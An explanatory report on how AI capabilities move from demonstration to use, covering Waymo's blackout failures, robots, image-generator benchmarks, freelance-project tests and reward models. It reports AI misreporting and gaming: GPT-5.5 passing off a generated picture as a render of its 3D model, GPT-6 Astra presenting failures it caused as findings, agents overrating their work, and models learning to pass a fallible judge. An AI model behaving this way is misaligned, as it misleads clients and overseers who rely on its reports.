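A few remote workers can support many cars when the cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose each of the 829 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, and a worker can handle one request per minute. These two numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car. The workers would receive about eight requests a minute on average. If the cars' problems are independent, more than 17 requests in the same minute would be very unusual, so 20 workers could nearly always answer every request immediately.

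If a blackout raises each moving car's chance of needing help in any given minute to 5%, the 20 workers at first receive about 41 requests a minute, and a queue forms. The queue grows until so many cars are stopped that those still moving send only 20 requests a minute. At that point, 400 cars are moving and about 430 are waiting, with an average wait of over 20 minutes. A fivefold rise in each moving car's need for help has increased the wait from almost nothing to long enough to block a street.

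The problem was worse in practice because a car that blocks an intersection holds up others, which may then need help too. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard for a system that handles each car separately. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and remote workers can't help a car without a connection to it.

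The same event then overloaded a second group of Waymo staff, who answer its hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one wait on hold lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask for less help there. Brooks compares the original check to a debugging feature that engineers normally hope to make unnecessary before a large deployment. Waymo's changes should help in the next blackout, but they may do little in an earthquake or a flood, when hundreds of cars could need help with situations Waymo hasn't programmed them to handle.

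Passengers could not notice this weakness on ordinary days because it could appear only when many cars needed help at once. Even a large number of successful rides on normal days is little evidence of how the service would perform in that situation.

### Will robots take as long?

Understanding AI quotes the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, who think robot manipulation today feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. There are good reasons to expect a similar delay between demonstration and paid service, because robots have given impressive demonstrations but still fail in unfamiliar situations. Galbot's robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse needs about five minutes of training for every new item, much as Waymo has to map every new city. 1X's Neo will depend on remote operators, who could face a queue of requests for help if a faulty update left every robot stuck at once.

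In one way, household robots have a harder job than self-driving cars, because they have to do many tasks, and nearly all of them involve touching things. Driving is a single task, the car mainly has to avoid contact, and lanes, signs and laws make roads similar to one another.

But much of what delayed Waymo applies less to household robots. A robot that drops a sock hurts nobody, so its maker doesn't need safety evidence equivalent to hundreds of millions of miles of driving before selling it, or a city's permission to operate it. Companies can start with harmless chores and add others later, whereas a car on a public road has to deal with pedestrians from the first day. This argument is weaker for heavy robots with legs, which can injure someone even while doing a harmless chore.

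The best argument for a shorter delay is that robots now learn faster. In August 2026 Generalist announced a model that could do a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon said the same of its S1 model, for tasks of up to ten minutes. If these claims hold up, companies will need far less time to get a robot to do a chore for the first time. But Google's cars had their first successes within about two years, and engineers spent the following decade on the cases where they failed. Learning from one example would shorten the overall delay a lot only if the same models also cope better with situations that nobody showed them. They might, since models with broader training seem to recover from more kinds of mistakes, but the companies' announcements don't show that they do.

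A reasonable guess is that robots for narrow, harmless jobs will arrive much faster than driverless taxis did, while a robot that can work alone in a home with small children will take about as long as the taxis did.

### Why software can move faster

The comparison is weaker for AI that exists only as software. To provide more rides at the same time, Waymo has to buy, charge and clean more cars. A software company with enough computers can offer a new model to millions of people on the day it is ready. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. It made frequent mistakes, but people could still use it because they could ignore a bad answer or ask again.

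Where software has to act alone and its mistakes can do serious harm, as in prescribing medicine, a delay like Waymo's could well happen again. Companies may also run into the same problem as Waymo if they have employees approve their AI systems' unusual decisions. A few employees are usually enough, but a single change, such as a new tax rule, can make thousands of decisions unusual at once, which is more than they can review.

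People who want to use AI to cause harm face few of the obstacles that slowed Waymo down. They don't have to prove that a system is safe, get a permit or satisfy customers, and some of them can tolerate many failures. A dangerous capability could therefore go from demonstration to misuse in less than the 15 years between Google's first cars and open service in San Francisco. Waymo's long struggle with rare situations is more relevant to attacks that have to work on the first try, because an attacker who can't rehearse will run into some rare situations too.

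## Image generators: a three-year bet and the errors that remained

Companies released image generators and chatbots while both still made obvious errors, because users could try again. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter named Vitor $100 that within three years AI would master composition, which means giving each object in a request the right attributes, parts, number and position. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had just come out, was bad at this. Alexander expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research." Vitor thought solving them might take AI with a real understanding of the world.

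Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. There were five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth

- a man in a factory, in oils, who is looking at a cat in a top hat

- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art

- an astronaut in space, in 3D, with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms

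- a farmer with a red basketball in a cathedral, as pixel art

On June 1, 2025, the best available generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one picture was correct in every detail for at least three of the prompts. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Generator | Prompts passed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | None | 0 |
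| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | Cat (Alexander also counted the llama and the farmer) | 1 (Alexander claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Cat, farmer | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | Cat, farmer, llama | 3, by Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | All | 5 |

Alexander claimed he had won the bet after three months, and his readers objected. The data-labeling company Surge AI then asked ten of its raters to judge Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, five accepted the best llama picture, and none thought the figure in the cathedral looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures alone. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or said the bell was on the llama's tail. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

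The final result was much clearer. GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander was right about the outcome but far too optimistic about the speed, even though he was watching the technology closely; the improvement took almost three years, not a few months. Prediction market users made a similar mistake in 2023, when they gave a 62% chance that AI would pass by the end of that year.

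### One picture in ten

A prompt passed if at least one of ten pictures was correct, which is a weak standard. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, gives the count for each prompt in the January 2024 check. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine pictures out of ten and the farmer in two, and both counted as passes. Its 30 pictures for the other prompts were all wrong, as were all 50 from Midjourney. A generator that gets a prompt right once in 15 pictures has about an even chance of passing, by the same formula used for the best take of a robot video.

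The standard suits an illustrator or forger who can pick the best of ten pictures, but not a program whose pictures nobody checks. GPT-4o's five correct first tries are better evidence of reliability, but they would still be compatible with a success rate as low as 55% if the prompts were equally hard.

### Marcus's objection and Alexander's answer

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them or on similar examples. Marcus gave GPT-4o a new prompt with five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. It failed all four times. In the first picture, the man had both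 arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because he believes the limits are inherent in language models.

Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball on top of it. The prompt was new but similar to the five in the bet, so the model had learned more than how to draw those particular pictures.

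Other tests from the same summer are harder to interpret. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) gave ChatGPT three chances at each picture, with an explanation of what was wrong after each failure. ChatGPT failed on 11 of the examples in November 2024 and did much better by July 2025. But many of the prompts came from 2022 reports, so the improvement could partly reflect training on them.

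Alexander had also found that GPT-4o couldn't correctly draw a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He thinks AI and people differ in degree here, and compares the model to a person who hears a long request once and has to keep it all in working memory. Similarly, language models could multiply two-digit numbers without writing anything down but failed with three digits. Alexander admits he can't prove this, and the comparison is imperfect because the prompt remains available to the model throughout.

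His explanation fits Marcus's test fairly well. Marcus's prompt has about ten details. If each independently has an 80% chance of being right, the whole picture will be right about 11% of the time. The generator would then have a 63% chance of failing four times in a row, so the failures can be explained without any special inability. The same generator scored about 80% on a later test with crowded scenes, so that rate is realistic.

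Working memory is a poor explanation for another famous failure, though. In June 2025, Marcus asked Google's Imagen 4 for a watch showing 3:20, and the hands were wrong (*Image generation*). The request contained only one object and one time, so there was little to keep track of. How the generators work helps explain both this error and the one with the fox.

### Why the astronaut wore the lipstick

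Most image generators of 2022 were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures.

1. In training, a computer takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε to get x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε. When a is close to 1 the picture is nearly clean, and when a is close to 0 almost nothing but noise is left.

2. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to make its predictions more accurate, over hundreds of millions of pictures.

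3. To make a new picture, the computer starts with pure noise. It removes a little of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this, often a few dozen times.

4. The prompt guides every step. Another network, the text encoder, turns the words into lists of numbers, and each region of the picture takes in a weighted mixture of them.

The problem arises in the last step. In a prompt for a red sphere and a blue cube, the weights determine how strongly "red" affects each region, but they don't ensure that "red" affects the same region as "sphere." The text encoder has to link the two words, and early encoders often failed to do so.

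DALL-E 2 relied on an encoder called CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. Recognizing the things in a picture is usually enough to pick its caption from a large batch. A batch would almost never include both a fox in lipstick held by an astronaut and a fox held by an astronaut in lipstick, so training did little to teach the encoder to tell them apart. Surge AI described the result as a "bag-of-words model," meaning one that registers which words are present but not how they fit together.

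A generator that ignored grammar and assigned three colors to three objects at random would be right one time in six. With ten tries, it would have an 84% chance of producing at least one correct picture. DALL-E 2 did worse than that on the bet because it combined the elements in the most plausible way, such as putting lipstick on a person rather than a fox. Alexander's prompts were hard mainly because they asked for unlikely arrangements.

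Better text encoders and better captions reduced the problem. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on detailed captions written by another AI model, which described the positions and colors of objects. Some generators still had the problem in 2025. Imagen 4 failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut, and it mixed up the colors and shapes in a small stack of blocks.

### Ten past ten

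A clock has no second object to take the wrong attribute, but one arrangement is much more common than the others. Watch advertisements nearly always show 10:10, and generators trained on such photographs tend to draw 10:10 too. A diffusion model learns roughly how probable each picture is given its caption. By Bayes' rule,

P(hands | prompt) ∝ P(hands) × P(prompt | hands)

The first factor on the right is how common a position of the hands is in the training pictures. The second is how likely the caption is given that position. Suppose, hypothetically, that 900 of every 1,000 watch photographs show 10:10 and one shows 2:35. A caption that includes "2:35" would have to be 900 times as likely to accompany a picture of 2:35 as a picture of 10:10 to make the two positions equally probable. But people who caption watch photographs rarely mention the time, so the model gets little evidence about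 which words go with which angles. Generators usually exaggerate the prompt's influence so that pictures follow it more closely, but this can't help much if the model has learned almost no connection between the words and the angles.

Generators probably have the same problem with wine glasses. Photographs show the glasses partly full, so generators drew them that way even when the user asked for wine up to the brim.

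*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four older generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Flux.1, drew clocks showing a requested time. A clock counted as correct if both hands were within 6 degrees of the right position, and fewer than 1% passed. A generator that drew random times would pass about 0.3% of the time, so the requested time had almost no useful effect. When asked for a fraction of a round object, such as part of a pizza, the same generators were correct about 20% of the time.

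Güzelant and colleagues then gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the angles of the clock hands directly. At h hours and m minutes, the hour hand is at 30h + m/2 degrees from the top and the minute hand at 6m, so 2:35 means 77.5 and 210 degrees. The system turns each angle into its sine and cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree, which are only 2 degrees apart on the dial, get nearly the same numbers. A small network converts these numbers into one artificial word for each hand and inserts both words into the prompt. After training, between 63% and 78% of the clocks were right, depending on who or what read them.

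Even an old generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 2022, could draw the clock hands correctly once it had a usable instruction and suitable training. Some of the gain may have come from the training pictures, which covered all 12 hours instead of clustering around 10:10. Clocks and fractions needed separate training, which fits Marcus's warning that a solution to one known problem may not help with the next.

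### Planning before drawing

Companies found a more general remedy in using language models to help make the picture. Some models, including GPT-4o, both read the request and generate the image, so they don't depend on a separate encoder like CLIP. In other systems, a language model rewrites the request before a diffusion model draws it. According to *a new top banana* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 pauses before drawing to split the prompt into objects, work out where each should go, and check the spelling and position of any text. This is close to Alexander's 2025 guess that harder prompts would need a model that could plan a picture and check its progress against the request.

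Rewriting the prompt can by itself improve images a lot, according to *Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It tested image generators on prompts that imply something without stating it. A prompt might say that someone squeezes a ripe tomato in their fist, and a good picture would show the juice bursting out. OpenAI's o3, a language model, then worked out the implications and added them to the prompts. The average score of an open generator, Qwen-Image, rose from 49.3% to 72.7%. Its score on logic puzzles rose from 41.1% to 85.1%, because o3 had already solved the puzzles and the generator only had to draw the answers. OpenAI's GPT-Image, which already had a language model's help, improved less, from 69.0% to 79.9%.

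A written plan can't fix every error. Even when the rewritten prompt explicitly specified square wheels on a car, the generator drew round ones. As with the clock, it drew the object's usual appearance despite clear instructions. Planning can also make a picture worse. When the generator BAGEL reasoned about the prompt first, its score on implied details rose from 34.1% to 41.9%, but its score on details stated in the prompt fell from 46.4% to 39.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning left out some of what the user had asked for.

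Checking the finished picture should help more with such errors. If a generator is right one time in three, its attempts are independent, and a perfect checker lets it try three times, it will succeed about 70% of the time. But the checker has to detect the mistake, and Marcus found in 2025 that GPT-4o misread its own pictures. Retrying also doesn't help a generator that always draws clocks at 10:10, because each attempt repeats the same error.

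### Crowded scenes, counts and charts

Li and colleagues' main benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers much denser scenes than the bet. It has 1,080 prompts and about 13,500 yes-or-no questions about the pictures. A composition prompt asks for around 20 details. The score is the share of details that are right, so a picture with errors can still score well. The best of 38 generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 89.7% of the stated details right and 82.7% of the implied ones. GPT-Image, which had won Alexander's bet, got 79.8% of the stated details right.

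If each detail had an 89.7% chance of being right and errors were independent, only about one picture in nine would have all 20 correct. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the hardest pictures. The test may favor Google's generators somewhat, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions.

*MathGen* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on 350 plain mathematical drawing problems, 50 in each of seven areas. Each generator got one attempt per problem, and the whole picture had to be right. Computer programs checked the pictures, mostly without AI judges, by measuring lines, colors and shapes. They agreed with human judges 95.4% of the time.

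| Problem | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-1.5 | FLUX-2 (best open model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact counts | 48% | 56% | 8% |
| Angles | 54% | 24% | 2% |
| Fractions | 50% | 54% | 8% |
| Graphs of functions | 70% | 22% | 2% |
| Plane geometry | 72% | 70% | 42% |
| Set diagrams | 42% | 20% | 8% |
| Solid geometry | 40% | 28% | 8% |
| All | 53.7% | 39.1% | 11.1% |

With 50 problems per area, each percentage could easily be off by more than ten points, so the test doesn't show which of the two leading generators counts better. It does show that both often failed at something a child can do. Nearly all the wrong counting pictures had the right kind of object in the wrong number. A picture of 17 apples looks about as natural as one of 18, and a caption is more likely to read "a bowl of apples" than to give the exact number.

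Liu and colleagues also put 70 of the problems into realistic scenes. Nano Banana Pro's success rate fell from 42.9% to 32.9%, and GPT-Image-1.5's from 38.6% to 18.6%. Of the 30 generators in this comparison, 19 did worse in the realistic scenes and seven did better.

These scores are low, but some had risen quickly. The original Nano Banana, which Google released in August 2025, scored 22.9% overall on MathGen and 10% on graphs of functions. Nano Banana Pro, released in November, scored 53.7% overall and 70% on graphs. Someone who used the August results to predict what generators would be unable to do for the next few years would have been wrong about graphs by November.

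Human raters found different weaknesses. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,000 detailed judgments of 14 generators from 2025 and earlier. The benchmark has 3,600 tasks, and three people rated each picture and marked the objects or regions that were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, artworks and photographs averaged close to 0.78, while screenshots and information graphics averaged about 0.55. The errors included pie charts whose percentages didn't add up to 100 and receipts whose totals didn't match the items.

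Editing was harder than making a picture from scratch. The average rating for following instructions was 0.72 for new pictures and 0.46 for edits. Some generators returned the original unchanged, and others drew an entirely new picture, which OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit did about 17% of the time. An editing model has to make the requested change and preserve the rest of the picture, and its training may favor one of these tasks over the other.

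One result in ImagenWorld puts Marcus's point about training data in a better light. Qwen-Image did unusually well on pictures with a lot of text, apparently because its makers had created many text-heavy training pictures. If so, targeted data helped with a whole category of problem, which is much more useful than learning the answers to five prompts.

### The newest generators

Image generators are known for failing to draw clocks that show a requested time, and the best recent evidence on this comes from *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026). In October 2026, Cazzaniga asked generators for pictures with three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Two AI models read every clock without being told the generator or the requested times, and agreed on 96% of them. A third model, or in a few cases Cazzaniga, settled the rest. A clock counted as right if the minute hand was within five minutes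 of the requested time and the hour hand was close to its proper place. The table shows the results for 20 current generators.

| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No time | Does not apply | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Accuracy varied greatly between generators, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and two of ByteDance's generators came close. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10, regardless of the time requested. With digits, 43% of individual clocks were right. Because some generators nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed, 34% of the pictures had all three clocks right, rather than the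 8% expected if errors had been independent.

MAI Image 2.5 went from none right to nine out of nine when it had the drawing to follow. Like the experiment with Stable Diffusion, this suggests the model could draw the clock hands but couldn't work out their position from words. Describing the position more precisely didn't help. Nano Banana Pro, the leader on both broader benchmarks, was weak on clocks even with the drawing.

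Whether AI can draw a clock in late 2026 depends on which generator one tries. Someone who tested only Flux.2 would conclude that nothing had changed since 2022. For predicting what a determined user could do with AI, the best generator matters more than the average one. But the sample is small. Each current generator made only nine pictures with the times in digits, so one that got all nine right could still fail occasionally.

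Rankings by popular vote don't reveal these differences. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, people choose between two pictures without knowing which generator made each one. In September 2026, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with a rating of 1195, against 542 for DALL-E 2. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the newer generator about 98% of the time. But Nano Banana Pro ranked above Seedream 5.0 Pro, which was far better at clocks. Voters judge the whole picture, and most requests don't include a clock.

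The other well-known failures are at different stages:

- Attributes on the wrong object have mostly gone from short prompts in the leading generators. They remain in crowded scenes, though less often than before.

- Short text is usually legible. On Li and colleagues' test, Nano Banana Pro got 98.1% of the requested text right, while an older generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, got 9.5%.

- Labels on maps and diagrams can still be badly wrong. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) discussed a mislabeled map in a presentation that August, which Reuters had traced to OpenAI's tools. This is a single case, and the map may not have come from OpenAI's newest generator.

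- Full wine glasses were widely reported as solved once GPT-4o could make pictures in 2025, but those reports were mostly single examples.

- Hands with six fingers have become rare in ordinary pictures from leading generators, judging by everyday use. There is less evidence about how often they still occur, and ImagenWorld's raters were still marking distorted human figures in pictures from 2025 models.

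- Exact counts were unreliable in late 2025, and MathGen's results don't include anything newer.

The newest generators are probably better at counting than those MathGen tested. Tongyi Lab's *Beyond Basic Generation* scored generators on 56 abilities, and GPT Image 2 came about five points ahead of a group that included Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI has since released two further versions. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from November, promises more precise editing; imprecise editing was one of the main weaknesses in ImagenWorld. It also reports that people make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools. Even if only 1% had a serious mistake, that would be 40 million a week, so examples of failure will be easy to find for a long time.

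That makes Marcus's forecast for the end of 2027 likely to come true in a weak sense. A stronger version would require simple new prompts on which the best generator fails most of the time. Such prompts were easy to find in 2025. Prompts for clocks no longer meet that standard, and it is unclear how many other subjects still do.

### Do generated videos obey physics?

A video generator has to put objects in the right place and keep them consistent over time. Marcus asked OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo for a video of someone writing a phrase in a daily planner. Veo's video had the words on the page from the start. This is an anecdote, but researchers have also run controlled tests.

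Saman Motamed and colleagues published a test called Physics-IQ in January 2025. They filmed 66 physical events, such as collisions and pouring liquids, twice each from three angles. The generators received the beginning of a video and had to continue it. A score of 100% meant that the continuation matched the real video as closely as the two real takes matched each other. No generator reached 30%. Looking real was a separate ability from moving correctly. Sora scored about 10%, but its videos looked the most realistic, and an AI judge could tell them from real ones only slightly more often than by guessing.

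Scores then rose quickly. In April 2025, Sand AI reported 56% for its Magi-1 model when given several seconds of video first. Generators from late 2026 may well score higher.

Another experiment, presented by Bingyi Kang and colleagues at a conference in 2025, helps explain the errors. They trained video generators on simple simulated shapes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In one test, the training videos showed slow and fast balls but none at medium speed. When the model had to continue a video of a medium-speed ball, the ball sped up or slowed down until it moved like those in the training videos, although a ball that nothing touches should keep its speed. The model had copied the nearest familiar case instead of learning the rule, much as the image generators had with 10:10. Larger models and more data greatly improved the results for familiar speeds and sizes,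 but not for those outside the training range.

These were small models trained on very little besides moving shapes. A generator trained on millions of real videos has far fewer gaps in its training data, but the remaining gaps could still matter for robots. The system that came second in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge predicts future video along with the robot's movements. If it wrongly predicted that a rolling cup would speed up, the robot would reach for it in the wrong place.

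## Paid creative projects, fiction and mathematical invention

Someone who orders an animated advertisement needs scenes that match each other, keep time with the voiceover and arrive in a file that opens. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, models that can run programs and use a computer over many steps, can finish jobs like this. The index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects, including product designs, videos, architectural drawings and games.

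Mazeika and colleagues began with the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork. They dropped those that need physical labor, such as local photography, and those whose results take a long time to appear, such as getting a website to rank higher in searches. They then paid 358 freelancers for samples of past work, each with the instructions, the input files and the finished product. After several rounds of review, 240 projects in 23 categories remained, including some from outside Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

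The collection leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

Three people compare each AI product with the professional's and decide by majority whether the AI succeeded. To succeed, its work must meet the brief as well as the professional's does and be acceptable to a reasonable client. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of projects on which an agent succeeds its automation rate. They first tried judging the work with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

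The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. The team also rechecked every product the judges had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard.

| Agent | Scores published | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
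| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The best agent of 2025, Manus, succeeded on six projects. Professionals had charged $1,720 for those six and about $144,000 for the whole collection.

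### Reasons for rejection

Poor quality was the most common problem in 2025, affecting 45.6% of the products, followed by missing work (35.7%), corrupted files (17.6%) and inconsistencies (14.8%). Some products had several of these problems. For example, agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next.

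Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially in architecture and games, where checking means moving through a building or playing the game. Many of the failures have little to do with taste, since anyone who plays an eight-second video can tell that most of it is missing. A lack of imagination doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. The agents did best on creative jobs with simpler products, such as logos, sound effects for a retro video game, and separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment.

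### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The record rose more than sixfold in under a year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some outlets gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so the best current rate is probably higher.

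Part of the increase came from a better setup. The agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent reviewed each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found this review especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable product would cost about $950, while professionals charged about $630 on average. The true cost is lower because most projects finished under the limit.

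One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then supplied a picture from an image generator as if it were a view of that model. The picture looked good, and a judge had to open the 3D file to discover that it was fake.

This kind of checking is hard to automate. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate matched that of human judges on older models. On newer models, it accepted far more than people did, 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products compared with 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress but not measure how much acceptable work an agent produced.

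How long a creative job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The agents' success rates did not fall as the hours a person needed went up. The agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones, including digital art, in minutes.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind the survey of robots, has tested whether models can do its staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would have rejected every product or sent it back for revision.

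The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. When Epoch asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models.

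Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a new round in November. None of the six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

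The lack of any success is partly due to the choice of tasks. By October, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing at the ones that remain.

The models' preference for their own output is a more serious limitation. A model that can't distinguish better work from worse has little basis for revising its own, so extra time and money may not help. This also fits the Remote Labor Index results, which improved when an independent critic was added.

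### Fiction and sameness

Whether readers prefer AI fiction to human fiction depends on their expertise and on how the model was trained. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers trained in creative writing programs compete with three AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 experts and 131 ordinary readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which came from AI. When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, the experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the models were further trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Ordinary readers tended to prefer the AI passage in both cases.

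The median cost of the further training and writing was $81 per author, according to an earlier paper on the experiment written with the law professor Jane Ginsburg. So a model can cheaply learn what these experts liked if it has enough examples. But the passages were at most 450 words long, and the task was imitation. The experiment doesn't show that AI can hold a plot together for a whole novel or develop a new style.

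Comparing two passages also can't show whether a model writes much the same thing every time. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, a larger one that called time a river and a smaller one that called it a weaver. The researchers also compared answers to many open-ended requests by converting each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, so switching to another company's model adds little variety.

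This may not bother someone who needs one metaphor, but it matters more to a publisher who receives a thousand manuscripts or a client who pays for an advertisement that stands out.

### Why taste is hard to train

Models improve through feedback on large numbers of attempts. For many problems in mathematics and programming, a computer can provide this feedback by checking the answer or running the code. No program can reliably check whether a story is moving, so companies usually train on people's preferences.

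1. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.

2. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

3. The company trains the original model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

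The scores reflect the raters' habits as well as the quality of the answers. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters tend to favor typical text even when it is no better. Suppose an answer y gets the score u(y) + α log π₀(y), where u(y) is its quality, π₀(y) is the probability that the model would have given it before this training, and α is the strength of the raters' bias. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is a model that gives y with a probability proportional to

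π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters, and it makes common answers more common. Suppose three equally good metaphors start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α/β is 2, training changes these to about 78%, 17% and 5%. The river metaphor can therefore come to dominate even if raters don't think it is better than the weaver metaphor, as long as they slightly prefer what sounds familiar.

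Reward models also make mistakes, which matter most when good work is rare. If a share p of attempts are good, and a judge accepts all of those plus a share b of the bad ones, the share of accepted work that is good is p/(p + (1 − p)b). The center's AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while people accepted only 6.3%, so the judge must have accepted at least 12% of the bad ones.

| Share of attempts that are good | Good share of accepted work, judge that passes 12% of bad attempts | Good share of accepted work, judge that passes none |
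| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 89% | 100% |
| 10% | 48% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 100% |

When the judge is fallible, extra attempts at a hard job mostly produce more bad work that passes. A model trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to produce bad work that passes, because it earns the same reward as good work.

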